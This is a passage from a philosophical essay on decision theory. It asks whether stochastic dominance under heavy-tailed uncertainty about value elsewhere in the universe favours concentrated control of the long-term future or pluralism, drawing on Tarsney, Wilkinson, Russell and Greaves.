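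When both options have heavy tails, the theory can unexpectedly favor pluralism. Suppose the size of humanity's future has tails like those of the Aquila game, whoever is in charge, and the controllers determine only its value per unit of size, which follows the running example. Concentrated control still has the higher average value per unit, but total value has no finite average under either option. When ε is very small, the truncated total is proportional to 0.3 for pluralism and to 0.6² × 1 − 0.4² × 0.5 = 0.28 for concentrated control. Pluralism's lead grows without limit as ε shrinks.

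The probabilities are squared because of how heavy these tails are. A 60% chance of an enormous future has the same upper tail as the certainty of one 36% as large. With the slightly lighter tails of the astronomer's prior, the figure for concentrated control is about 0.34, which makes it the better option. Tarsney's theorems don't apply to such cases, because they assume that each option has finitely many possible local outcomes. Pluralism's advantage grows if we add an independent background whose upper and lower tails are both as heavy as the Aquila game's. If the long-term future could be that large, uncertainty about value elsewhere might favour shared control, even for an agent with no aversion to risk.

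## What if how well things go here is linked to how well they go elsewhere?

If we learned that most civilisations in distant galaxies had rulers who filled them with misery, we would presumably become less willing to hand our own future to one person. The theorems of Tarsney and of Pomatto and colleagues do not allow for this reaction because they assume that background value is independent of both the choice and how well the chosen option turns out.

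### Shared causes of success and failure

Whatever leads powerful beings to value what is good might contribute to success both here and elsewhere. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines the hope that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would work out what makes the future valuable and want to bring it about. If so, even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this. But whatever would lead a dictator here to value what is good, such as very strong arguments or something in the nature of good experiences, would probably influence rulers in other galaxies too.

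Forethought sets out three possibilities. Beings who start with different preferences might hardly converge at all, humans might converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, or a fair share of all three might converge. Forethought considers convergence among humans alone the least likely, because shared human preferences are too vague to single out a narrow set of values. Something about the world itself would have to draw people to the same values, and it would presumably draw aliens as well. An agent who is unsure whether to expect no convergence or broad convergence should therefore think that good rulers elsewhere are more likely if rulers here are good.

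Forethought doubts that convergence will be widespread. Even if there are moral facts, the correct view might strike most people as alien, and they might avoid learning it, or learn it and not care. These doubts make a good ruler less likely, but the link between how well things go here and elsewhere remains, because it comes from our uncertainty about how far convergence goes.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on philosophy, describes a similar range of views in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. On one view, there are facts about what everyone should want, and species that build intergalactic civilisations tend to discover them. On another, reflection is so unstable that a person's final values could depend on whether they drank a cup of coffee before starting. If an agent knew the second view was true, the outcomes under different rulers would be roughly independent. But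 an agent who gives some credence to both views can't treat the outcomes as independent, because each civilisation's fate is evidence about which view is right.

Moral uncertainty can also create a link, whatever anyone's motives, because someone who is unsure what is good is unsure about the value of every civilisation at once. Suppose they wonder whether suffering matters far more than happiness. If it does, a universe with plenty of both is worth less than they had hoped, and a cruel ruler here would do more damage. (This comparison assumes that a single scale can measure value under both answers, which is debatable.) Pluralism might also be worse than they had hoped. Forethought warns that groups sharing power could extort one another by threatening to create things the other side considers terrible. If bad things weigh much more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats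 could destroy most of the future's value. Learning that suffering matters more could therefore lower the value of both sole and shared control, and the choice depends on which it lowers more.

### A condition to replace independence

The theorems don't apply when background value and local value are linked, but a small change to Tarsney's formula shows what dominance then requires. Let B be background value and β its density, and let C and P be local value under concentrated control and under pluralism. The chance of reaching a total t under concentrated control, minus the chance under pluralism, is

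∫ β(b) Δ_b(t − b) db.

Here Δ_b(x) is the difference between the two options' chances of yielding at least x, given that background value is b. In the original formula, this difference was the same for every b.

Δ_b(x) is zero outside the range of possible local outcomes, so only backgrounds close to t matter. If the background is wide and the link changes gradually, β and Δ_b are nearly constant over that short stretch, and we can use their values at b = t. The area under Δ_t is the difference between the two options' expected local values when background value is t. The advantage of concentrated control at t is therefore approximately

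β(t) × (E[C | B = t] − E[P | B = t]).

With independence, the bracket in the running example is always 0.1. With a link, it varies with background value, so concentrated control dominates only if it has the higher expected value at every level of background value, not just on average. When the two expected values are very close, the spread of local outcomes also matters, so the approximation isn't enough to settle the question. If pluralism has the higher expected value over a wide range of background values, it gives a better chance of reaching the totals in that range. Widening the distribution doesn't change this, because it shrinks β(t) without changing the sign of the bracket.

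### Good rulers in good universes

Suppose a ruler turns out good with probability 0.4 in the worse half of possible universes and 0.8 in the better half. (These numbers, like those in the running example, are artificial.) Concentrated control has an expected value of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 in the worse half and 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 in the better half. Its average is still 0.4, and pluralism still yields 0.3 in both halves.

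Concentrated control no longer dominates, because it is worth less than pluralism in the worse half. The table shows this for a Laplace background of scale 10, which was easily wide enough for dominance without the link. It also shows the opposite link, where a good ruler has probability 0.8 in the worse half and 0.4 in the better half.

| | Chance of a total below −20 | Chance of a total of at least 20 |
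|---|---|---|
| Pluralism | 6.57% | 6.97% |
| Concentrated control, no link | 6.52% | 7.06% |
| Concentrated control, good rulers likelier in good universes | 6.72% | 7.27% |
| Concentrated control, good rulers likelier in bad universes | 6.32% | 6.85% |

An agent with r(p) = p² values a gamble at the expected value of the worse of two independent draws from it. When the background is very wide, the worse draw comes from the worse half of universes with probability 0.75. Suppose good rulers are likelier in good universes, so that concentrated control adds 0.1 on average in the worse half and 0.7 in the better half. The agent then values concentrated control at 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.25, relative to the same background, and picks pluralism.

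The opposite link makes concentrated control worth 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.55. Concentrated control works like insurance in this case, because it does best when everything else has gone badly. It doesn't first-order dominate pluralism, which is more likely to reach very high totals. But with the Laplace background in the table, it does second-order dominate pluralism, so every risk-averse agent who can evaluate both options should prefer concentrated control.

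If good rulers are likelier in good universes, the amount that the agent with r(p) = p² will give up for safety no longer shrinks towards zero as the background widens. It stays at 0.15 (the difference between 0.4 and 0.25). Uncertainty about value elsewhere can swamp the risk that this particular ruler turns out badly, but not the risk that rulers turn out badly in the same universes where everything else does.

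A much weaker link can prevent dominance. If the overall chance of a good ruler stays at 0.6, concentrated control falls below 0.3 in the worse half once the chances in the two halves differ by more than about 13 percentage points. The agent with r(p) = p² switches to pluralism when they differ by about 27 points, and more risk-averse agents switch sooner. Nobody has a good estimate of this difference, but 13 points would seem small to someone who seriously doubts whether power and reflection lead to good values.

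If the background consists mostly of other civilisations with rulers like ours, the link could be very strong. Suppose there is a 25% chance that only 30% of such rulers turn out good, and a 75% chance that 70% do. The overall chance of a good ruler is still 0.6. With many civilisations, individual luck averages out, so background value is negative only if the lower figure is correct. A ruler here is then worth −0.05 on average, compared with 0.55 if the higher figure is correct. The agent with r(p) = p² gives the worst quarter of universes a weight of 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375, so concentrated control is worth about 0.29, slightly less than pluralism. The link would be weaker if most of the uncertainty concerned something else, such as how well animals fare on planets with no civilisation.

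The direction of the link is also uncertain. Dai attributes to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky the view that moral facts exist but only humans are likely to discover them and be moved by them. Someone undecided between this view and broad convergence should see little link, because a human ruler would probably do well on either view. The opposite link requires universes in which others tend to find the good and humans tend to miss it, as well as universes in which the reverse is true. That is possible, but harder to justify than a common cause that helps or hinders everyone.

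### When the choice itself is evidence

Background value might also not be independent of the choice itself, and whether it is depends on which probabilities a decision-maker should use. The usual illustration is Newcomb's problem. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing 1,000 dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if they expected you to take only that box, and nothing if they expected you to take both. Causal decision theory considers only what your choice can cause, so it recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed one. Evidential decision theory considers what your choice is evidence for. It recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do that almost always find the million.

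Choosing concentrated control here can't affect a galaxy beyond our reach, but it may be evidence that similar beings facing a similar choice also choose it. A causal decision theorist can treat the results of their choices as background, allowing for any link between those results and how our own ruler turns out, while an evidential decision theorist treats them as part of what is at stake. In Tarsney's framework, which is neutral between the two theories, other agents' choices count as background only if they are suitably independent of one's own.

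Someone who favours causal decision theory may not be able to ignore these other choosers. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruistic agent who is unsure which decision theory is right should hedge. If many distant agents choose as we do, far more is at stake under the evidential theory than under the causal one, so the agent should follow it when the two conflict, even if they are significantly more confident in the causal theory.

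Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that evidential decision theory leaves almost no room for risk aversion in moral choices. The argument builds on the effect that made a hundred gambles acceptable to Stefánsson's planner. If the results are independent, taking the gamble with the higher expected value enough times will almost certainly do better than taking the safe option as many times, and most risk-averse agents will prefer it. An evidentialist doesn't need to face the choice repeatedly, because choosing once is evidence that many others choose the same way.

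This matters for the choice of controllers, which otherwise looks like the clearest case of a gamble taken only once. Suppose several civilisations face the choice in the running example, are certain to choose alike, and get independent results. An evidentialist with r(p) = p² would prefer concentrated control if there were at least about 17 of them, including ours. If the choices are only partly correlated, ours is weaker evidence about the others, but the evidentialist would still prefer the gamble if there were enough civilisations.

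This argument does not apply to some agents when the number of choosers is finite. Under constant absolute risk aversion, the penalties for independent risks add up, so the agent with a = 1 would prefer pluralism even with 17 million civilisations. Wilkinson recognises this exception and uses theorems from a companion paper, *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, to show when other agents come to rank options by expected value.

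The stronger version of the argument assumes an infinite universe with infinitely many correlated choosers. Wilkinson compares infinite worlds using Expansionism, which adds up the differences in value between two worlds within a growing distance of some point in space and time. One world is better if it eventually gets ahead and stays ahead, whatever the starting point. If the gambles' results are independent, a world in which all the correlated choosers take the gamble with the higher expected value is certain to be better by this test, so even the most risk-averse agent should take it.

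As discussed earlier, concentrated control can dominate in infinite worlds only if a theory of value can compare worlds with different backgrounds. Wilkinson's argument avoids this problem because the choice is evidence about infinitely many places, so we can hold everything unconnected with the choice fixed.

### What the evidential argument assumes

Wilkinson assumes that value is additive and that distant lives count as much as nearby ones, which anyone concerned with total value will probably accept. The argument also requires that an agent's choice provide evidence about others that the agent's desires hadn't already provided. Evidentialists sometimes deny that choices provide such further evidence when critics raise medical examples, in which a harmless act is a sign of a disease but doesn't cause it. They say that once you know you have the urge to do the act, doing it may tell you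 nothing more about whether you have the disease. Wilkinson argues that this reply doesn't apply to distant agents, because similar agents also respond to their urges in similar ways, and you learn how they respond by seeing what you do.

There may also be agents whose choices tend to be the opposite of ours. They don't reverse the result as long as they are a minority, and Wilkinson thinks we should expect this. The people we know are more often like us than systematically opposed to us, and it would be strange if we lived somewhere unrepresentative in this respect.

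An agent also doesn't have to be sure that the universe is infinite. Wilkinson thinks that a probability of 0.01 or even 0.001 is enough, since an infinite gain at those odds outweighs any finite loss for most risk-averse agents. An agent could avoid this conclusion by giving utility an upper limit or by ignoring small probabilities, though Wilkinson argues that attitudes strong enough to do this would lead to bizarre choices in other cases.

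For the choice of who controls the future, the most troublesome assumption is that results elsewhere are nearly independent of results here. Wilkinson allows some dependence, because a version of the law of large numbers still holds if the correlation between results fades to zero as the choosers get further apart. The correlation does seem to fade this way for local accidents. But if rulers here tend to go wrong because power corrupts minds like ours, or because the moral truth fails to motivate them, the same could be true of similar rulers at any distance. An infinite universe would presumably contain near-copies of our ruler, in nearly identical circumstances, arbitrarily far away.

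Similarly, an insurer that covers many houses can pool the risk of kitchen fires, but not the risk of a flood that hits all of them. Suppose the chance that a ruler turns out good is either 0.4 everywhere or 0.8 everywhere, with equal probability. Concentrated control will then average about 0.1 per civilisation in the first case and 0.7 in the second, however many civilisations choose it. The agent with r(p) = p² values concentrated control at 0.25 per civilisation and picks pluralism, even as an evidentialist. Even in an infinite universe, neither option is then guaranteed to produce the better world, so attitudes to risk matter again.

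Independent background value could still settle the choice, but the uncertainty required depends on the kind of risk the choosers share. If their results are independent, a Laplace background makes concentrated control dominant at a scale of 2.77, as before, no matter how many correlated choosers there are. In the shared-uncertainty example, the scale must be at least about 0.42 times the number of choosers. With a million correlated civilisations, the scale would have to be roughly 420,000 best local futures, and the background value would have to come from sources unrelated to whether rulers tend to be good.

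When a group is deciding whether to take power for itself, an evidentialist must also consider how likely a good ruler is given that the group decides to do so. Willingness to take control might be a bad sign about the group's values, and about the values of similar groups elsewhere. If this lowers the probability of a good ruler below about 0.53, concentrated control no longer has the higher expected value, and Wilkinson's argument favours pluralism.

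## Should value we cannot affect bear on the choice at all?

Suppose the agent with r(p) = p² thinks there is a 50% chance that we are alone in the universe, and that if we are not, the amount of value elsewhere could vary very widely. In the running example, this agent narrowly prefers concentrated control. If astronomers then publish evidence that raises the chance to 60%, the agent switches to pluralism, even though nothing has changed about the people who might take power, the institutions that would restrain them, or anyone who will live under them.

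Many people will see this as a refutation. They will say that who should govern our future cannot depend on how many beings live in galaxies we will never reach, since those beings have no stake in the decision. If a bad ruler leaves our future 0.8 worse than pluralism would have, that loss is the same whether the rest of the universe is crowded or empty. And it would be strange to tell the victims of such a ruler that the gamble was reasonable because nobody knew how things were going outside the observable universe. Tarsney raises the same worry about life-or-death choices in general, and accepts that the dependence looks counterintuitive at first.

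### What the ancient Egyptians have to do with it

An earlier version of this objection is well known in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. On the average view, one outcome is better than another if the average welfare of everyone who ever lives is higher. A child whose welfare would be 5 therefore makes the world better if everyone else averages 4, and worse if they average 6. The ancient Egyptians count towards that average, so a couple deciding whether to have the child might need to find out how well the Egyptians lived. The philosopher Jeff McMahan made this objection in 1981, and Derek Parfit later gave the famous version. The total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, avoids the objection because a child with a good life adds the same amount however well the Egyptians lived.

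But the problem returns when a total view of value is combined with some attitudes to risk. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) proposes a principle to rule out the simplest cases. Under this principle, Background Independence, adding the same known value to every outcome of two options never changes which is better. Agents with constant absolute risk aversion satisfy it, as do agents who follow Buchak's theory and whose utility equals value. Most other concave utility functions violate it. The agent introduced earlier, with the utility function −exp(−0.1x) − 0.01 × exp(−x), chooses concentrated control if the rest of the universe is known to be worth 0, and pluralism if it is known to be worth −2.

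An agent can satisfy Background Independence and still let distant value affect their choice, because the principle covers only backgrounds whose value is known. The agent with r(p) = p² ignores any known background but changes their choice when the background becomes uncertain. Wilkinson regards this as a second, somewhat milder form of the Egyptology objection, because the choice depends on the agent's ignorance about Egypt even though no particular fact about Egypt would change it.

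### Methuselah's box

Tarsney tries to make this dependence seem less strange by imagining a universe with only one sentient being, Methuselah. His life so far has been neither good nor bad, and he will only ever make one choice. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 happy years and otherwise none. The gamble is worth 150 years on average. Tarsney thinks Methuselah may choose either option, and arguments about what works best in the long run can't settle the matter, because he won't face a series of such choices.

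The second version adds a magic box. After Methuselah chooses, the box will draw a random number from a Cauchy distribution centred on 0 with a scale of 10,000. He will receive that many extra years, happy if the number is positive and unhappy if it is negative. Happy and unhappy years cancel, so his life will be entirely one or the other. With the box added, the gamble dominates.

| Chance that Methuselah's total is at least | 100 years for sure | 10% chance of 1,500 years |
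|---|---|---|
| −20,000 years | 85.31% | 85.33% |
| 100 years | 50.00% | 50.16% |
| 1,500 years | 45.57% | 45.73% |
| 20,000 years | 14.82% | 14.86% |

The gamble is also ahead at every other total, because it meets Tarsney's sufficient condition. Its upside is 0.1 × 1,400 = 140 and its downside is 0.9 × 100 = 90, a ratio of about 1.56. That ratio is larger than the change in the density of the box's number, which varies by a factor of at most 1.16 over any stretch of 1,500 years.

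Without the box, Methuselah had a good reason to play safe, because the safe option guaranteed him at least 100 happy years. The box removes that guarantee, and the gamble now gives him a better chance of getting at least 100. He therefore loses his reason for preferring the option with the smaller average, even though the box doesn't change what either option adds to his life.

Tarsney then replaces Methuselah with Alice, who believes that only the total amount of happiness matters. She can do 100 years' worth of good for certain or take a 10% chance of doing 1,500 years' worth, and her uncertainty about happiness elsewhere has the same distribution as the number in the box. On her view, it doesn't matter whose happiness it is or where they live, so her position is the same as Methuselah's and she should gamble.

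This seems right for Alice, but it is less clear that the example should persuade anyone who doesn't already share her view. Methuselah lives through all his years, so 1,500 happy ones compensate him for 1,500 unhappy ones, but nobody lives through the total for a universe. If our future goes well and a distant galaxy is full of misery, our good future does not compensate its inhabitants. Someone who thinks this matters will reject the step from one life to many, and the example gives them no independent reason to accept it. But they then disagree with Alice about what is valuable, and the argument here weakens the case for pluralism only for people who, like Alice, care about the total.

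### What if Methuselah opens the box first?

Tarsney's reply faces a harder problem when the order of events changes. Suppose Methuselah has the risk function p², with utility equal to years of happy life. If he opens the box before choosing, he will value the gamble at 0.1² × 1,500 = 15 years and take the 100 years instead, whatever number he finds. If the box is still closed when he chooses, he must gamble or accept a dominated option. So he gambles, knowing that whatever the number is, he would have taken the 100 years had he seen it.

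He even has a reason not to open the box. He can predict that if he opened it, he would take the 100 years, and given what he knows now, gambling with the box closed dominates that plan. A cautious agent choosing who controls the future is in the same position. If someone offered to tell them exactly how much value exists elsewhere, they would expect to choose pluralism whatever the answer was, so they might decline.

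Wilkinson makes this into an argument against caution about long shots, called the Indology objection because we know even less about the ancient Indus Valley than about Egypt. If you already know which option you would prefer after years of researching what happened there, whatever you discovered, there seems to be no reason to do the research before choosing. Wilkinson concludes that we should rank the options now as we know we would rank them later. Together with dominance and Background Independence, this leads to what Wilkinson calls Fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good for certain.

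Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, identifies the key principle. If one option would not be better than another whatever the answer to some question, then it isn't better before the question is answered. Russell finds this plausible but argues that principles of this kind are unstable. In their general form they count against Fanaticism, and only restricted versions support it.

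The St Petersburg game shows the trouble most clearly. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The game's expected value is infinite, so someone who maximises expected value prefers it to any finite amount. Now take two such games, played independently, and add 1 to every prize in the first. The first game dominates the second, because it offers the same chances of slightly bigger prizes. But once the first game has been played, its prize is finite, so the expected-value maximiser would rather have the second game, still unplayed, whatever that prize is. This example is adapted from one by Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, which Wilkinson also discusses in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

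So expected-value maximisers can't use the principle against cautious agents without also condemning themselves. But their difficulty arises only when expected values are infinite, whereas Methuselah's arises even when the background has a finite average, since a Laplace distribution with the same scale also makes the gamble dominant. How much this difference helps them depends on cosmology, because the astronomer's prior makes the expected size of the universe infinite.

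### Ignoring the background leads to risk neutrality

If supporters of pluralism consistently ignore value we cannot affect, and also respect dominance, they cannot be risk-averse. Ignoring that value therefore does not rescue their risk-averse reasons for sharing control unless they give up dominance.

Anyone who claims that value we cannot affect should not bear on the choice will first have to limit the claim to background value that is independent of the options, because Russell proves that an unrestricted version contradicts dominance. Suppose someone plays a St Petersburg game if a coin lands heads under option H, or if it lands tails under option T, and otherwise gets nothing. H and T offer the same chances of the same prizes, so they are equally good. Now suppose that a distant galaxy also gets H's payoff, from the same coin and the same game.

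| Probability | H here, H there | T here, H there |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 8 |
| and so on | the same | the same |

With H both here and in the distant galaxy, the total is nothing half the time and otherwise twice the game's usual prize. With T here and H there, exactly one of the two places always plays. The second arrangement dominates, so what happens in the distant galaxy breaks a tie between two options that don't affect it. Russell takes this as a reason to distrust our intuitions about irrelevance more generally, even though they are strong.

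Wilkinson avoids the contradiction by requiring irrelevance only for independent backgrounds. The dominance theorems use the same kind of background, and the restricted principle is enough to rule out caution.

Suppose an agent values concentrated control as highly as a sure amount c, pluralism at 0.3, and a Laplace background of scale 10 at some finite amount z. If independent backgrounds are irrelevant because their values are just added to the value of each option, the agent values concentrated control plus the background at c + z, and pluralism plus the background at 0.3 + z. But concentrated control dominates pluralism when this background is added to both, so c must be at least 0.3, and the agent cannot prefer pluralism. More generally, with a wide enough background, concentrated control dominates any sure amount below 0.4, and any sure amount above 0.4 dominates concentrated control.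 So c must equal 0.4, the expected value of concentrated control.

Pomatto and colleagues use essentially this argument to prove the result described earlier, that a valuation which respects dominance and adds up across independent gambles must be the expected value. Their main theorem guarantees a suitable background, and additivity lets them subtract the background's value from both sides. They then fix a gamble's value exactly by comparing it with sure amounts just above and just below its average. Wilkinson points out that the conclusion doesn't require numerical valuations, since dominance and the restricted principle together imply every verdict of expected value theory except ties.

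The background in this argument is hypothetical. Even an agent who knew that we are alone would have to be risk-neutral if they thought that a wide, independent background *would* be irrelevant. The irrelevance principle is therefore more damaging to pluralism than Tarsney's argument, in which the width of the real background limits how much risk aversion an agent has to give up.

Treating backgrounds as irrelevant also removes the protection against long shots that Tarsney counted as an advantage of relying on dominance. Wilkinson observes that if the alternative is a sure benefit v and the long shot succeeds with probability ε, a Cauchy background with a scale of v/ε is wide enough that some prize would make the long shot dominant. If the sure benefit is one life and the probability is 10⁻³⁰, the scale is 10³⁰ lives. Our real uncertainty might be far smaller, but if backgrounds are irrelevant,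 an agent who would take the long shot with that background must take it with any other.

There is a gap in the dilemma, though a narrow one. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion values a gamble X at

−(1/a) × ln E[exp(−aX)],

and this formula respects dominance and adds up across independent gambles. It avoids the result because it doesn't give a finite value to every gamble that the proof needs. Someone who only ever faced thin-tailed gambles could therefore be cautious, respect dominance, and ignore the background. But any credence in a wide enough Laplace background makes the formula give minus infinity for every option. To use this way out, one has to be certain that the universe has thin tails, which is an odd thing for someone to need if their complaint was that the rest of the universe shouldn't matter.

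An agent could also reject dominance over total outcomes, as people do if they care about the difference they make. Those who accept dominance must give up either risk aversion or the claim that value we cannot affect is irrelevant to the choice. Supporters of pluralism who rely on risk aversion are better off giving up the irrelevance claim, because they can then at least argue that uncertainty about value elsewhere may be small, or that we may be alone in the universe.

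### Caring only about our own civilisation

The objector may not value what happens in distant galaxies. Someone who cares only about our own civilisation can leave the lives beyond it out of the total without violating any principle of rational choice.

Narrowing one's concern doesn't usually do much to preserve the case for caution. Tarsney argues that even people who care only about their own welfare plausibly have heavy-tailed uncertainty about it. Most choices are also small compared with everything else that could happen to the chooser. But the choice of who controls the long-term future is large even for a whole civilisation. By definition, controllers decide how the future is used, so little of comparable size is left as background. The past, as we have seen, is far too small. In the running example, an agent with a parochial outlook and moderate risk aversion can therefore choose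 pluralism.

This boundary is hard to justify. People who worry about the next billion years generally do so because they think a life matters just as much if it comes later. It would be awkward for them to add that a life matters only if it is within about 16.5 billion light years of us. A descendant of ours near that boundary might have no more in common with us than an alien beyond it. One could say that we have special ties to our descendants, as parents do to their children. That is a respectable position, but it makes the case for pluralism depend on partiality towards our own lineage, so someone who is impartial has no reason to accept that case.

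One compromise is to give distant value some weight, but less than local value. A weight of w has the same effect as multiplying the background's scale, s, by w, so with a Laplace background concentrated control dominates if w × s is at least 2.77. To prevent this, the weight must be below about 2.8% if s is 100 best local futures, and below about 0.028% if s is 10,000. A moderate discount is therefore not enough when the background is very wide. The discount would have to be severe, or grow steeply enough with distance to limit the background's total value.

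Tarsney also considers agents for whom the total is only one consideration among several, such as keeping promises. If these other considerations add to the value of an option, the background still affects the choice, and it will usually be large compared with them. Tarsney suggests that only the most extreme views outside consequentialism give ordinary considerations a weight close to that of even a billion lives. When our whole future is at stake, Pluralism's shortfall of 0.1 is equivalent to 10⁵¹ lives, so fairness would have to be worth that much to make up for it by being added to the total. A rule that forbids seizing power whatever the consequences, by contrast, doesn't place the wrong on the same scale.

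### If the value of a universe is not a sum

Tarsney's theorems assume that total value is the sum of background value and local value, and several theories of value deny this. One is the average view, but it includes distant beings in the average, so it can't be justified by saying that they are irrelevant. In a large universe, it also behaves much like an additive theory.

Suppose there are 10⁵⁴ beings elsewhere with an average welfare of 2, and our future could contain 10⁵² lives with an average welfare of 5. Those lives would raise the average for the whole universe by about 0.030, and half as many would raise it by about 0.015. The improvement is almost proportional to the number of lives, as it would be if each life contributed its welfare minus 2. In an otherwise empty universe, the average would be 5 regardless of the number of lives.

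In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Teruji Thomas prove general results of this kind. When the population we can't affect is large enough, the average view ranks options the same way as a "critical-level" view, which adds up each person's welfare minus a fixed amount, here the average welfare elsewhere. A range of egalitarian theories likewise rank options the same way as theories that add up welfare after giving extra weight to people who are badly off.

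This restores additivity but not necessarily independence, because the amount to subtract from each life depends on how well things are going elsewhere. If concentrated control and pluralism lead to equally large populations, the subtraction affects both equally and concentrated control keeps its lead of 0.1. If concentrated control leads to a larger population, its lead shrinks as the average elsewhere rises, and if that average is high enough, pluralism is ahead. This blocks dominance, as linked outcomes do. If we are alone, or the other inhabitants are few compared with 10⁵² lives, the theories don't converge.

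### Two places to put a limit on value

Many people doubt that value can keep growing in proportion to the number of happy lives. Perhaps each additional galaxy of flourishing people adds a little less than the one before, and there is a limit to how good things can get. Whether this helps pluralism depends on what the limit applies to.

If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, it is just another concave utility function and gives no protection against dominance. Tarsney notes that dominance depends only on how outcomes are ranked, and a universe with a higher total is still better than one with a lower total, even if only slightly. With a Laplace background of scale 10, concentrated control has a better chance of reaching any given total, so it also has a better chance of reaching any given level of a value that rises with the total, however slowly.

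A limit on what our own civilisation can contribute is a different matter. Suppose a local future with a total of x contributes

(1 − exp(−x)) / (1 − exp(−1)),

so that the best local future still counts as 1 but each further unit adds less. Pluralism's 0.3 then contributes 0.41, and the bad outcome of concentrated control contributes −1.03 instead of −0.5. The expected contribution of concentrated control falls from 0.4 to 0.19. Pluralism now has the higher expected value, so it wins without any appeal to risk aversion, and uncertainty about the rest of the universe works in its favour. A Laplace background with a scale of about 2 is enough to make pluralism dominant. The result doesn't rely on counting bad futures so heavily. If losses level off in the same way as gains, the bad outcome contributes −0.62 and concentrated control averages 0.35, which is still below 0.41.

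Russell describes a model in which nearby events and distant events each have a bounded utility, and the value of the universe is the sum of the two. An agent who maximises the expected sum respects dominance, never lets distant events affect a choice about nearby ones, and needn't favour tiny chances of enormous value. Of the positions open to the objector, this one is closest to what they wanted.

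Its drawback is that the value of a life depends on which side of a boundary it falls. Once the far side is close to its limit, no improvement there can make up for a large loss here. Under the formula above, two civilisations together contribute 1 if one reaches the best local future and the other is worth nothing. If the same total were divided equally between them, they would contribute 1.24, even if every individual life were just as good.

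The result also depends on whether our descendants count as one civilisation if the expansion of the universe eventually separates them. If they do, pluralism has the higher expected value. If they count as three equal groups, and the formula applies to each group's total separately, concentrated control has the higher expected value again, because each total lies on a straighter part of the curve.

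## Why does aversion to making things worse oneself escape the result?

Supporters of pluralism can stay risk-averse and still ignore the rest of the universe if they give up dominance over total outcomes. Many people give it up without noticing, because they worry that they themselves will do harm or achieve nothing. Someone who could help a small group take power might worry about being responsible if it went badly, and no discovery about distant galaxies would ease that worry.

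Difference-making risk aversion is aversion to risk in the change one makes relative to a default, usually what would happen if one did nothing. An agent with this aversion may think that a life in a distant galaxy matters as much as a life here, and still be cautious only about what their own choice adds or takes away.

### Subtract first, then weigh the risk

Call each way the world might be a state. A state settles everything the agent is unsure about, including how much value exists elsewhere and how each possible set of controllers would behave. Let A(s) be the total value in state s if the agent chooses option A, and let D(s) be the total value in that state under the default. An ordinary risk-averse agent applies some cautious rule W to the totals. A difference-making agent subtracts the default in every state and then applies the rule to what is left:

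score of A = W(A(s) − D(s)).

Here W gives the sure amount that the agent considers as good as the gamble. W could come from Buchak's theory or from a concave utility function. The default always scores 0, so the agent departs from it only for an option with a positive score.

Total value is background value B(s) plus local value L(s), and B(s) is the same whichever option the agent chooses. So

A(s) − D(s) = [B(s) + L_A(s)] − [B(s) + L_D(s)] = L_A(s) − L_D(s).

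The background cancels out before the agent weighs risks. This doesn't affect a risk-neutral agent's choices, because the average difference between two options equals the difference between their averages. But if the agent is risk-averse, losing the background removes everything the dominance theorems rely on.

In the running example, suppose pluralism is the default. Switching to concentrated control gains 0.7 with probability 0.6 and loses 0.8 with probability 0.4. With r(p) = p², the switch scores −0.8 + 0.36 × 1.5 = −0.26, so the agent keeps pluralism. The score is the same whether the background has a scale of 10 or 10 million, and whether or not we are alone. Infinite worlds are also less of a problem, because the agent only has to compare worlds that share a background and differ only in our region.

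This agent also avoids Methuselah's predicament. If the background is independent of how the controllers turn out, learning its value leaves the score at −0.26, so the agent has no reason to avoid learning it.

But with a Laplace background of scale 10, concentrated control dominates pluralism, so this agent's choice of pluralism is less likely to reach any given total value. The conflict is greater if good rulers are more likely in bad universes. In the earlier example of this, concentrated control worked like insurance, and every ordinary risk-averse agent who could evaluate both options preferred it. The difference-making agent still scores it at −0.26, because subtracting the background value removes the correlation that made it good insurance. Caution about one's own contribution can therefore make the universe worse on average and more likely to end in a terrible state.

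### Swap and sweeten

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) develops the main case against this attitude. It starts with Mustafa, who, like Buchak's donor, is tempted to split his money between two charities, although one looks slightly better on average. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good, so if their prospects are independent, splitting lowers the chance that his whole gift is wasted from 50% to 25%. Another donor, Evie, believes that reducing the risk of human extinction does the most expected good, but her gift has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing extinction, so she is tempted to fund global health instead.

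People in these positions often say that they are avoiding risk. Greaves and colleagues point out that this explanation works only if they mean risk in the difference they make. Someone averse to risk in how well the world goes might be especially keen to prevent extinction.

Their central example, Swap and sweeten, depends on a fair coin. The table gives the total value of the outcome, where x is a small positive number.

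| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

Option A adds 10 units of value whether a coin lands heads or tails. Option B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails. If x is small enough, any difference-making risk-averse agent whose preferences vary smoothly with value will choose A.

Yet B stochastically dominates A. A third option, C, that gave 10 on heads and 20 on tails would offer the same chances of the same totals as A, and B is at least as good as C on heads and better on tails. An agent with r(p) = p² scores A at 10 and B at (20 + x)/4, so they choose A whenever x is below 20. At x = 19, they turn down an even chance of 10 or 39 for an even chance of 10 or 20.

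B looks risky because all of its benefit comes on tails. But the world would otherwise be worst on tails, so anyone looking only at the totals would count that in B's favour.

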